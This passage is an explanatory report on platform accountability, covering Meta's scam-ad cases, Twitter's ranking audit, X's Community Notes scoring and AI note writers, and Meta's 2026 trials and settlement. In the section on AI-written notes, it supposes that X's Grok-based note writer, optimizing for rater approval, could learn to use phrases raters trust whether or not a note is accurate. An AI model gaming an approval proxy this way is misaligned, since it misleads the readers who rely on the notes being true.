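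In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads. Its complaint alleges that Meta helped to "create, refine, and distribute" them, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office). The allegation may matter legally because Section 230 protects a platform from liability for other people's content but not for its own. Evidence like the AI-written ad variants that Meta offered Horwitz could support the state's claim.

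Meta faces its largest potential penalty in Europe. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platform safety, by failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies, including advertiser verification and better tools for reporting scams. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and can still respond before the Commission decides.

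The Commission could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion. That is far above the $1 billion in penalties Meta had expected, and more than it earned in a year from its higher-risk scam ads. But the Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024 and may never impose the maximum, so the threat has been less immediate than Taiwan's fine for each ad.

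## Twitter's self-audits, its staff cuts and Community Notes

Most of the internal figures on Meta's systems came out through leaks and lawsuits, but Twitter published one of its more awkward findings voluntarily. In October 2021, it reported that its ranking tended to amplify right-wing parties more than left-wing ones. A year later, Elon Musk bought the company, which he renamed X in 2023, and laid off nearly all of the team responsible for such audits. Since then, outside researchers have supplied most of the evidence about the feed. X's main answer to false posts is now Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections.

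### A control group without ranking

When Twitter introduced ranked timelines in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old chronological timeline. This group included nearly 2 million daily users. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared it with a sample of users who had ranked timelines. The experiment had been running for four years, far longer than most company holdouts. Their measure was:

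$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of users with ranking who see the tweets}}{\text{share of users without ranking who see them}} - 1$$

An amplification of 0% means ranking makes no difference, and 100% means it doubles the audience. The researchers measured amplification for tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six countries it helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The largest gaps were in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, which counts against the idea that ranking simply rewards extremism.

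However, when the researchers looked at politicians individually, they found no link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because a party's amplification also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from one party reach the same 100 people through chronological timelines, and ranking doubles each one's audience to 200. If both now reach the same 200 people, the party's amplification is 100%. If they reach separate groups, the party reaches 400 people and its amplification is 300%, although each politician's is still 100%. So the study does not show that ranking favored a typical right-wing politician over a typical left-wing one.

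The experiment probably understates the effects of ranking, because people in the control group still saw tweets that others had found through ranked timelines and retweeted. Twitter also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the system changed during the experiment.

Twitter said openly that it knew what was happening but not why, and that finding out why was "a significantly more difficult question." The ranking formula might have favored the right directly. But a formula with no political content could produce the same gap if right-wing parties tweeted in ways that drew more engagement, or had more active followers. Twitter could have tested this by changing one term of the formula at a time for random groups of users and checking whether the gap shrank. It said it needed more analysis before deciding on any changes, and gave the job of finding causes to its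 ML Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. (The team's acronym was META, but it had nothing to do with Facebook's parent company.)

The study was one of several audits Twitter released that year, including one on bias in how it cropped images. The study won the company some praise, for example in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. Twitter offered outside researchers only aggregated data, citing privacy, so they could check the calculations but not the raw records.

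### The layoffs after October 2022

Musk completed the purchase on October 27, 2022, and about a week later he laid off roughly half of Twitter's 7,500 employees, including almost everyone on the META team and its director, Rumman Chowdhury. Twitter had not yet published an explanation of the political gap.

The size of Musk's cut to the trust and safety department is less clear. Yoel Roth, who ran it, wrote on Twitter the next day that it had lost about 15% of its staff, and that the layoffs affected front-line moderators least. He resigned within a week. In a New York Times essay that November, he argued that he left because Musk was setting policy by personal decree, which left little use for a department meant to develop rules in a principled way.

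The department kept shrinking after he left. X told Australia's online safety regulator that its trust and safety staff worldwide had fallen by about 30% since the purchase, and that the number of engineers doing this work had fallen from 279 to 55. The regulator published the figures in January 2024. The loss of engineers may matter more, because they build the classifiers and demotions that reviewers depend on.

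Researchers can measure the increase in hate speech on the platform, but not how much of it the layoffs caused. Daniel Hickey and colleagues found in a 2025 paper in *PLOS ONE* that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher than in the months before the purchase, and stayed higher until at least May 2023. They said they could not attribute the increase to any particular policy. It began before the layoffs. Roth reported that just 300 accounts had together posted one slur more than 50,000 times in the days after Musk took over. Musk also restored many banned accounts that winter, so even the later increase has several possible causes.

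Musk said in November 2022 that views of hate speech had fallen by a third. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hickey's result, because Hickey's team counted posts, and hateful posts can increase while views of them fall. But only X has complete data on views, and in 2023 it ended the free data access that many outside researchers had relied on.

### What outsiders found in the feed

In February 2023 Smitha Milli and colleagues ran an independent audit, which they describe in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets and asked each person about every tweet.

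Tweets selected by engagement ranking expressed more anger than unranked tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). Users also felt worse about the other side after reading them. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than unranked political ones.

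Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets, showing each person the ten they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because people had rejected tweets from the other side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. A version that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one greatly reduced the attacks without making the timeline more one-sided. This suggests asking users what they want is useful but not enough, which YouTube also found when its surveys favored flat-earth videos for viewers who enjoyed them. But the test drew on only about 20 tweets per person, and it measured immediate reactions rather than lasting changes in opinion.

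A later study, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), looked at which political accounts gained from ranking before Twitter became X. Musk's account got disproportionately more exposure in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. Paying for verification did not affect an account's visibility.

The strongest evidence on lasting changes comes from a 2023 experiment on X, published in full as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Zhuravskaya et al., 2026). The researchers paid users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those moved to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to hold Republican policy priorities, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving people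 from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on their views.

The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed. Among people who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed a conservative account at the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Nobody switched to the ranked feed and then back, so the only evidence that its effects persist is indirect: longtime users of the ranked feed barely changed their opinions or the accounts they followed when they left it. People who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

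Neither switch changed how people felt about the two parties, and Facebook's 2020 feed experiments also found no change. But testing X's own ranking may not show whether any ranking can change these feelings. Gauthier and colleagues cite another independent experiment on X, in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. This changed how people felt about the other party.

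### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021, under Twitter's previous management, as a pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors propose a note on a post they consider misleading, and other contributors rate it helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first a note needed 84% helpful ratings, which a large group of like-minded users could supply by themselves. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced this vote. It predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

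$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the global mean, a baseline for all ratings.
- $i_u$ is the rater's intercept, or how generous this person usually is.
- $i_n$ is the note's intercept, or how helpful people find the note after allowing for everything else.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction if they are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

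The system estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, without being given labels for left or right. It chooses the values that best predict the ratings, so people who tend to agree get similar viewpoint values. X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40 and it passes some further checks. A note with an intercept of −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and anything in between needs more ratings.

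In the made-up example below, $\mu + i_u$ is 0.3 for every rater, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1.

| | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Overall | Intercept before penalty | Final intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 36 of 36 | 0 of 4 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Note B | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Under the old 84% vote, Note A would have passed and Note B would have failed. Under the new method, a viewpoint of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.2 fit Note A's ratings exactly, predicting 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for one side and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the other. Both sides liked Note B equally, so the intercept, not viewpoint, has to explain all of its support.

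The last column includes a penalty that is five times as heavy for large intercepts as for large viewpoints, so the system attributes support to shared opinions where it can. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the current penalty works like adding about nine imaginary average ratings to the note. Note B's 40 real ratings outweigh these. With only 20 equally favorable ratings, its intercept would be just under 0.35 and X would not show the note.

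X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, so outsiders can rerun the scoring. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) did this with the main component of the scoring. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that a note's position on the main viewpoint axis did little to distinguish published notes from rejected ones. This is good evidence that the system does not simply publish one side's notes.

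But the system measures agreement rather than truth. Note A might accurately correct a lie that one side believes and still get the same ratings. YouTube's classifier had a similar weakness, because it learned not to flag videos that its raters disagreed about.

### Accurate notes that arrive late

The notes that people see are mostly good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on the system for X's parent company, and the study covers only one topic, on which expert consensus is unusually clear.

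Notes also change what readers believe, at least for a while. In a 2022 survey of Twitter users by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw a note selected by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. In a randomized test on Twitter, people who saw a note on a tweet were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it.

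Miller and colleagues cite two other studies that found larger effects on spread. One found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and the other that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. These effects may be larger partly because each person who decides not to repost also stops everyone further down the chain from seeing the post.

Most of the damage has usually happened by the time a note appears. According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and earlier studies found that notes appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement. If a note cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of total engagement, and a 62% cut would prevent about 12%. During the 2022 US midterms, professional fact-checkers were slower still, with a median delay of four days after a false story first appeared.

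Many proposed notes are poor or unnecessary, so a low publication rate is not in itself a failure. But some good notes probably go unpublished because they get too few ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other main check and found that a third had ratings favorable enough for publication, but too few of them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% got no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

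His alternative would publish a note once its support was at least as strong as that of several notes X had already published. When he replayed 857,256 notes under this rule, it published 35,945 additional notes. Raters found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's method had published. The rule also missed about a quarter of the notes X published, and a replay cannot show how contributors would adapt to it.

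Elections are a particularly hard test for Community Notes because the two sides may not agree on even basic facts. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports on an October 2026 NewsGuard study of false claims about the US midterms on X. The vast majority of the claims NewsGuard checked had no note, including some that Musk had promoted. Renée DiResta, who has studied rumors in several US elections, built an AI note writer for the midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she still supports the idea of Community Notes but concludes that consensus "has its limits".

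### How raters could game it

Blocking a note can be much easier than getting one published. If one more person rates Note B "not helpful," its final intercept falls from 0.41 to 0.39 and it no longer qualifies. Most real notes are not this close to the threshold, but in simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Contributors also tend to write and rate notes on posts they disagree with.

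To get a bad note published, a group would need apparent support from both sides. Its members could build a history of rating like the opposing side, then use those accounts to approve the note. This takes more patience than ordinary vote stuffing, so requiring support from both sides does make manipulation harder.

Twitter's early defense was to ignore unreliable raters. In the 2022 version, at least two thirds of a person's early ratings had to match the algorithm's provisional label for the note. This rule, together with a test of how well contributors' own notes did, removed about half of all raters. It probably excluded many careless or malicious people, but it could also exclude someone who was often right when the majority was wrong.

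### Notes that AI writes

X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025, and daily publication of helpful notes rose by 86% over the following year. Miller and colleagues report that X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that contributors rated helpful in June 2026. It works in several steps:

1. A model predicts which posts could get a successful note.
2. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, research the post and draft notes.
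3. Other models reject drafts that they expect raters to dislike.
4. Once a submitted note has at least three ratings, another model checks it every minute and deletes it if it seems unlikely to succeed.

This uses volunteers' time efficiently, since the program's notes received only 22% of all ratings but made up more than half of the successful notes. However, the Community Writer is also an optimizer, and it targets approval by human raters, which is a proxy for accuracy. The most likely problem is uneven coverage, because a program that predicts approval will tend to avoid subjects that divide raters. It may add many notes on fake videos and few on disputed election claims. It could also learn to use the sources and phrases raters trust, whether or not the note is right.

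*Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), a newsletter item written with Indicator's editors, reports that six accounts running X's AI note-writing program wrote 55% of all helpful notes in September. It was not clear that X operated these accounts until its engineers described the program that autumn. DiResta argues that X has thereby taken back much of the power it had given to users. X's engineers reply that human raters still decide which notes appear, and that the program follows the same rules as any other AI writer.

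X can't force a note through, but it has a large say in what people get to rate. It also doesn't have to pay for Grok or for its own data, so it can draft notes on a scale few volunteers could afford. In June its accounts drafted about 240,000 notes to get roughly 3,600 helpful ones.

### Meta's replacement for US fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and adopt Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta started with X's published algorithm but does not publish the code for its own version. Unlike the old fact-checks, notes do not cause Meta to demote posts, so a note can reduce a post's reach only if people who read the note decide not to react to the post.

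Meta's main evidence of success is its 1.4 million US contributors, who produced more than 50,000 notes in the first year and a half. It also said that more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is only 0.036 notes per contributor. It is also about 90 notes a day across three very large platforms. Outsiders can't learn from these figures how often people see a false post before its note appears. Meta could estimate this from a random sample of views, as it does for prevalence.

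The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since the change. Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed Meta's notes on the election and found that contributors challenged politicians' posts but behaved differently from professional fact-checkers (*Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*).

Community notes may also depend on the professional fact-checkers they are replacing. Miller and colleagues summarize studies which found that notes on well-known false claims often build on published fact-checks. If Meta's funding helped pay for those fact-checks, ending the funding could eventually make community notes worse, including those on X.

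In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, and said it wanted them to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts. The Oversight Board responded by publicly urging Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Keeping both seems sensible, because fact-checkers can rule on a claim even when the two sides will never agree about it.

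## The 2026 trials of Meta

Twitter chose to publish its audit of political bias, while Frances Haugen had to copy Facebook's research in secret. In 2026 more of Meta's internal research became public through discovery, the legal process that lets people suing a company make it hand over relevant documents. States and users presented that research as evidence, and Meta now owes or faces billions of dollars in payments. This might lead other companies to fix the harms they find or to stop looking for them.

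### The verdicts and the settlement

| Date in 2026 | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | New Mexico, child safety (jury) | $375 million penalty |
| March 25 | Los Angeles, one user against Meta and YouTube | $6 million in damages |
| August 6 | New Mexico, child safety (judge) | $567 million fund and product changes |
| August 26 | Oakland, 29 states against Meta | Settlement with most states |
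| September 25 | New Mexico, Facebook's public statements (jury) | 26 of 29 statements willfully deceptive |
| October 21 | New Mexico, Facebook's public statements (judge) | $25 billion penalty |

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on its platforms. At the end of the jury trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each.

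Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. He ruled that they were. The August judgment from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court requires Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly to treat young people, and to change its products for five years. Meta said it would appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

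In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million, 70% from Meta and 30% from YouTube, and found that both companies had acted with malice (KFI AM 640, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case*, 2026). It then added $3 million in punitive damages. Google, which owns YouTube, said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a streaming platform and "not a social media site" (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

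Six million dollars is very little to either company, but more than 3,000 people and families have brought similar claims. If each won the same amount, the awards would total more than $18 billion.

The largest case went to trial in Oakland on August 18. Twenty-nine states accused Meta of illegally collecting young children's data, and some also accused it of designing its apps to encourage compulsive use. Meta calculated that it could face penalties of up to $1.4 trillion. Arturo Bejar, who had worked on Instagram's survey of bad experiences, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in the first week. Meta settled in the second week, before Zuckerberg took the stand.

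### How much of the $25 billion will survive?

New Mexico's other case concerned what Facebook had told the public about privacy, hate speech, misinformation and equal enforcement of its rules. It grew out of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The state's lawyers also questioned Zuckerberg about cross-check, the program that gave prominent accounts special treatment.

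The jury reached its total by multiplying statements by people. Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, explains that it counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the state's population, for each of 11 statements in major news outlets. For each of 15 statements in Facebook's own channels, it counted 1,386,648, an estimate of the state's Facebook users:

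$$11 \times 2{,}100{,}000 + 15 \times 1{,}386{,}648 = 43{,}899{,}720$$

At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been more than $219 billion. Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, plus 15% interest a year until Meta pays. The state had asked for $35–40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

Lawyers who spoke to Reuters expect a further cut. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that the law professor Peter Ormerod thinks the weakest point is that nobody proved any particular person saw the statements. Another law professor, Eric Goldman, asked how many times one company can dupe the same person. If an appeals court counted each resident only once, the maximum would be $10.5 billion. The March jury's count is probably safer, because the jury had to consider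 whether Meta's failure to explain the risks affected young people's decisions to use the platforms.

### Meta's research in court

To win a deception case, a state usually has to show that a company's statements didn't match the facts, and internal research can also show that the company knew they didn't. In 2021 Mosseri told Congress, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares such statements with a 2019 Instagram presentation on teenagers' well-being, which said that "addiction is common on IG."

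Meta argued that its denials could not be false because the standard psychiatric manuals do not list social media addiction as a disorder. The judge answered that an ordinary person could take the denials to mean that Meta did not design its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively, which a jury might find untrue. She ruled that the case should go to trial, but did not decide whether the statements were false. She also rejected many requests to keep exhibits secret when the only reason given was that they were "confidential" or "proprietary".

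The exhibits vary a lot in quality. "IG is a drug" is one employee's remark and has the same weakness as the casual posts in the Facebook Papers. The measurements quoted in Biedscheid's judgment are more useful. In an August 2022 presentation, staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behavior associated with problematic use. For 7.4% of them, this included using it late at night at times that probably cut into their sleep.

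An internal document from June 2019 reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who try to win children's trust to abuse them. This figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share for ordinary adults, but recommending any teenager to a groomer is a serious failure. A ranking model can learn that recommending more children's accounts to someone who looks at them will increase engagement, without any information about why that person looks at them. Bejar testified that the product was "very good at connecting people with interests", including an interest in children.

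The evidence that social media caused mental illness is weaker. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. He used published research and a 2023 state survey, adjusting for other influences the survey had recorded. A survey taken at one time can't easily show whether heavy use makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers use their phones more. Meta's experts said that studies had not definitively established causation, but Biedscheid found their approach too narrow. He did allow for other companies' share of the harm when he set the size of the fund.

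### Why the judge found Meta's reports insufficient

Meta publishes prevalence and other statistics in its Community Standards Enforcement Reports. Biedscheid found that these reports neither adequately disclosed the risks to young users nor corrected Meta's misleading statements. He relied partly on Nathaniel Lubin's testimony that the reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems, and that teenagers therefore cannot learn from them alone how often users actually encounter suicide content, eating disorder content or sexual exploitation.

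That criticism fits the proactive rate better than prevalence, but the judge's conclusion still seems right. A parent can't tell from the prevalence of rule-breaking posts how many teenagers get sexual messages from strangers.

The reports were also hard to find. Demonstrations in court showed that Meta's home page had no direct link to the section containing them, and that app users had to go through three menus to reach it.

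Biedscheid's remedy mostly addresses this second problem. Meta must show a banner with links to its safety information, once a week to users under 18 and once a month to adults. One link leads to the section with the enforcement reports, so more people may now find the statistics he considered insufficient. New users under 18 will see a screen about risks or safety tools every day for their first 30 days, and the state can edit these screens. But Biedscheid did not order a regular survey of teenagers' experiences, which would have supplied much of the missing information.

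He did set one numerical target. Meta must report the rate at which it detects new child sexual abuse material and improve that rate by at least 5% over the five years. If this means a relative improvement, a company that detects 40% of the material would only have to reach 42%. The rate also depends on an estimate of how much material Meta misses. If Meta bases that estimate on its own detection tools, the estimate will probably leave out the same material the tools miss, and Lubin's criticism will apply in full.

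Meta's reports to the police show why counting detections isn't enough. The head of New Mexico's unit for internet crimes against children testified that about 75% of Meta's reports required a warrant before officers could read them, because nobody at Meta had reviewed them. He called most of Meta's reports "junk tips." A large number of reports might look like diligence but leave investigators less time for real cases. Meta must now have a person check reports of new abuse material from New Mexico before sending them.

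### What Biedscheid refused to order

Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory. It argued that a court can make a factory stop its emissions but cannot close it or take over its production. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. This helped the state win but also limited what he was willing to order.

He ordered no changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or the design of Meta's recommendation algorithms, although he found that all of these contribute to compulsive use. He called the state's requests on algorithms "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable." He also thought that ordering Meta to change how it displays posts would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the liability shield that Meta has also invoked against lawsuits over scam ads.

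His other reason was that Meta was the only company in court. In a 2024 survey, 50% of American teenagers used Instagram daily, 57% used TikTok and 73% used YouTube. If Instagram alone became harder to scroll, some teenagers would probably spend that time on TikTok or YouTube instead.

Biedscheid was more willing to restrict features that do not affect how posts appear. Meta must stop sending most notifications to users under 18 at night and during school hours, and limit these users to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, about three hours a day. It must also give users a simple way to report an unwanted sexual advance, which Bejar could not find in 2023.

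Meta may no longer recommend a child's account to an adult with no connection to the child. This order restricts what the recommendation algorithm can do but leaves its design to Meta. The state could have asked for more orders of this kind, such as one requiring a fall in the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who report unwanted advances in a repeated survey, and let Meta decide how to achieve it. Such a requirement would at least be measurable, and it resembles a limit on emissions. The free speech objection would be harder to answer for harms that come from the posts themselves.

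The judge also refused to appoint a child safety monitor, because the state wanted the monitor to choose what to measure and what level was acceptable. Meta will instead report on its own compliance twice a year, and the state can return to court if it finds a violation.

### Why the settlement has several totals

News reports put the August settlement at between $12 billion and $18 billion. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) breaks down the total.

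| Part | Amount |
|---|---|
| The Oakland lawsuit | up to $16.7 billion |
| Privacy claims, including Cambridge Analytica | $459 million |
| Legal fees | $75 million |
| Separate agreement with Texas | up to $1 billion |
| Total | up to about $18.2 billion |

The commonly reported figure of $17.1 billion appears to cover the first two rows. Meta must pay $12.19 billion of that over ten years and owes the rest only if rival platforms accept similar rules and payments. The guaranteed part averages about $1.2 billion a year, roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

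Reports also differ on the number of states. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made its own agreement, and Florida and New Mexico stayed out. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal needed a judge's approval.

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and that only a parent can lift either. If rivals accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This is a sensible response to the problem that troubled Biedscheid, since Meta accepts the stricter rules only when its competitors do. But Meta would also owe about $5 billion more if they accept, so it has a financial reason to hope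 they refuse.

Teenagers will be able to choose a feed without personalized ranking, but they will have to switch to it themselves, and most people keep the default.

### An auditor whose reports may stay secret

Biedscheid had refused New Mexico an outside party to check on Meta, but the states got one in their settlement. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an independent auditor. The auditor can interview staff, inspect systems, see raw data and internal communications, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

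This access is much better than outside researchers usually get. A company can choose which summary statistics to publish, but an auditor with the raw data can recalculate them and look for what they leave out. However, the auditor's job is to check whether Meta carries out the settlement, which is narrower than checking whether teenagers are safer. For example, Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. It could meet that target by quickly rejecting valid reports, so the auditor would also need to check a random sample of the decisions.

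Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the Integrity Institute, welcomed independent checks on Meta's claims but pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and researchers would be unlikely to see the data. The settlement also ended a public trial in which Meta's executives were answering questions under oath, so outsiders may learn less than they would have from a few more weeks in court.

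Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how Meta detects predators would help them avoid detection. This doesn't justify hiding aggregate figures, such as the share of teenagers' reports that Meta wrongly rejected. The auditor could publish these and keep the methods confidential.

### When a study becomes a liability

According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's own research and internal messages. A company that had never done the research would have had fewer damaging documents to hand over.

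Suppose a study costs $1 million and would lead to product improvements worth $20 million. There is a 20% chance that it finds serious harm, and a 30% chance that such a finding later reaches a court and adds $1 billion in damages. These numbers are made up. The expected legal cost is

$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times \$1 \text{ billion} = \$60 \text{ million}$$

A company that cared only about money would skip the study, even though it would improve the product.

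Former Meta employees say the company also restricted research on virtual reality. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former staff had given Congress documents about this. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, then told a Senate subcommittee that Meta's lawyers had screened research on children's safety and discouraged or blocked some of it. They said the screening became stricter after Haugen's leak in 2021. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his own manager then ordered staff to delete the recording.

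Meta replied that the employees had put together a few examples to support a false story. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. This counts against the idea that Meta stopped such research altogether, but it doesn't rule out the narrower claim that lawyers kept researchers away from the most damaging questions.

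In a 2020 study, Meta and the research firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. According to a court filing by school districts suing Meta, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, the company halted the project and told staff that media coverage of Facebook had biased the results. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

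Meta's objection has some merit, because people know when they have quit Facebook and may expect to feel better. But a company that wanted the answer could have improved the study. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, working with Meta, later reported a much larger experiment from the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations. The halted study was therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, though the average effect seems small.

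Meta halted the study before Haugen's leak and the 2026 trials, so neither can explain the decision. Canceling research is also a poor way to avoid liability, because the school districts cited the cancellation as evidence that Meta had hidden what it knew.

### How much does ignorance protect a company?

In the Santa Fe case, much of the danger came from what Facebook said after its staff did the research. Mathew wrote that the company kept making promises after employees and researchers had found it could not keep them (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). Facebook could have reduced this risk by publishing the results or by no longer making the promises, without canceling any studies.

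Ignorance is not always a defense either. New Mexico's nuisance statute applies only to a company that acted "knowingly", but the state's older common law of nuisance does not require this, and Biedscheid found Meta liable under both. A company can also be negligent for failing to look for an obvious danger.

Knowing about a harm still increases many of the penalties a company can face. In Los Angeles, the finding of malice allowed the jury to double the damages. This does deter companies from doing research, but it most strongly deters those that plan to keep their findings secret and continue as before.

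Companies also have commercial reasons to study harm. In a 2023 presentation, Instagram staff reported that teenagers who said the app interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete it. A company that avoids such research may lose users without learning why. However, the risk of losing users gives a company little reason to study harms that do not drive people away.

### Making companies measure harm anyway

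A law could remove the choice by requiring every large platform to run the same survey of users' experiences. A regulator would write the questions, an independent firm would draw the sample, and the results would be public. No company could avoid the evidence by declining to collect it, and none would look worse than its rivals merely for asking. The results would also be harder to dismiss as a misleading selection of documents.

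Required measurement has two weaknesses. It covers only harms that regulators already know about, and companies will try to improve the required numbers by any means available, as Meta did with the scam ads that Japanese regulators could find. Changing some of the questions without notice would also help here.

Outside researchers can look for harms that nobody has listed. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers approved by a national regulator can get internal data from very large platforms to study serious risks to society. Biedscheid made a smaller change in New Mexico, requiring Meta to keep its existing research programs open to qualified researchers. University oversight boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies and which projects have merit, so Meta can't reject a project because it expects an embarrassing result.

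Access to data does not let researchers run their own experiments on the feed, though, and they also need to know what the company changed during data collection. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 had unusually good access, but their paper on feeds did not mention the emergency measures that affected the comparison.

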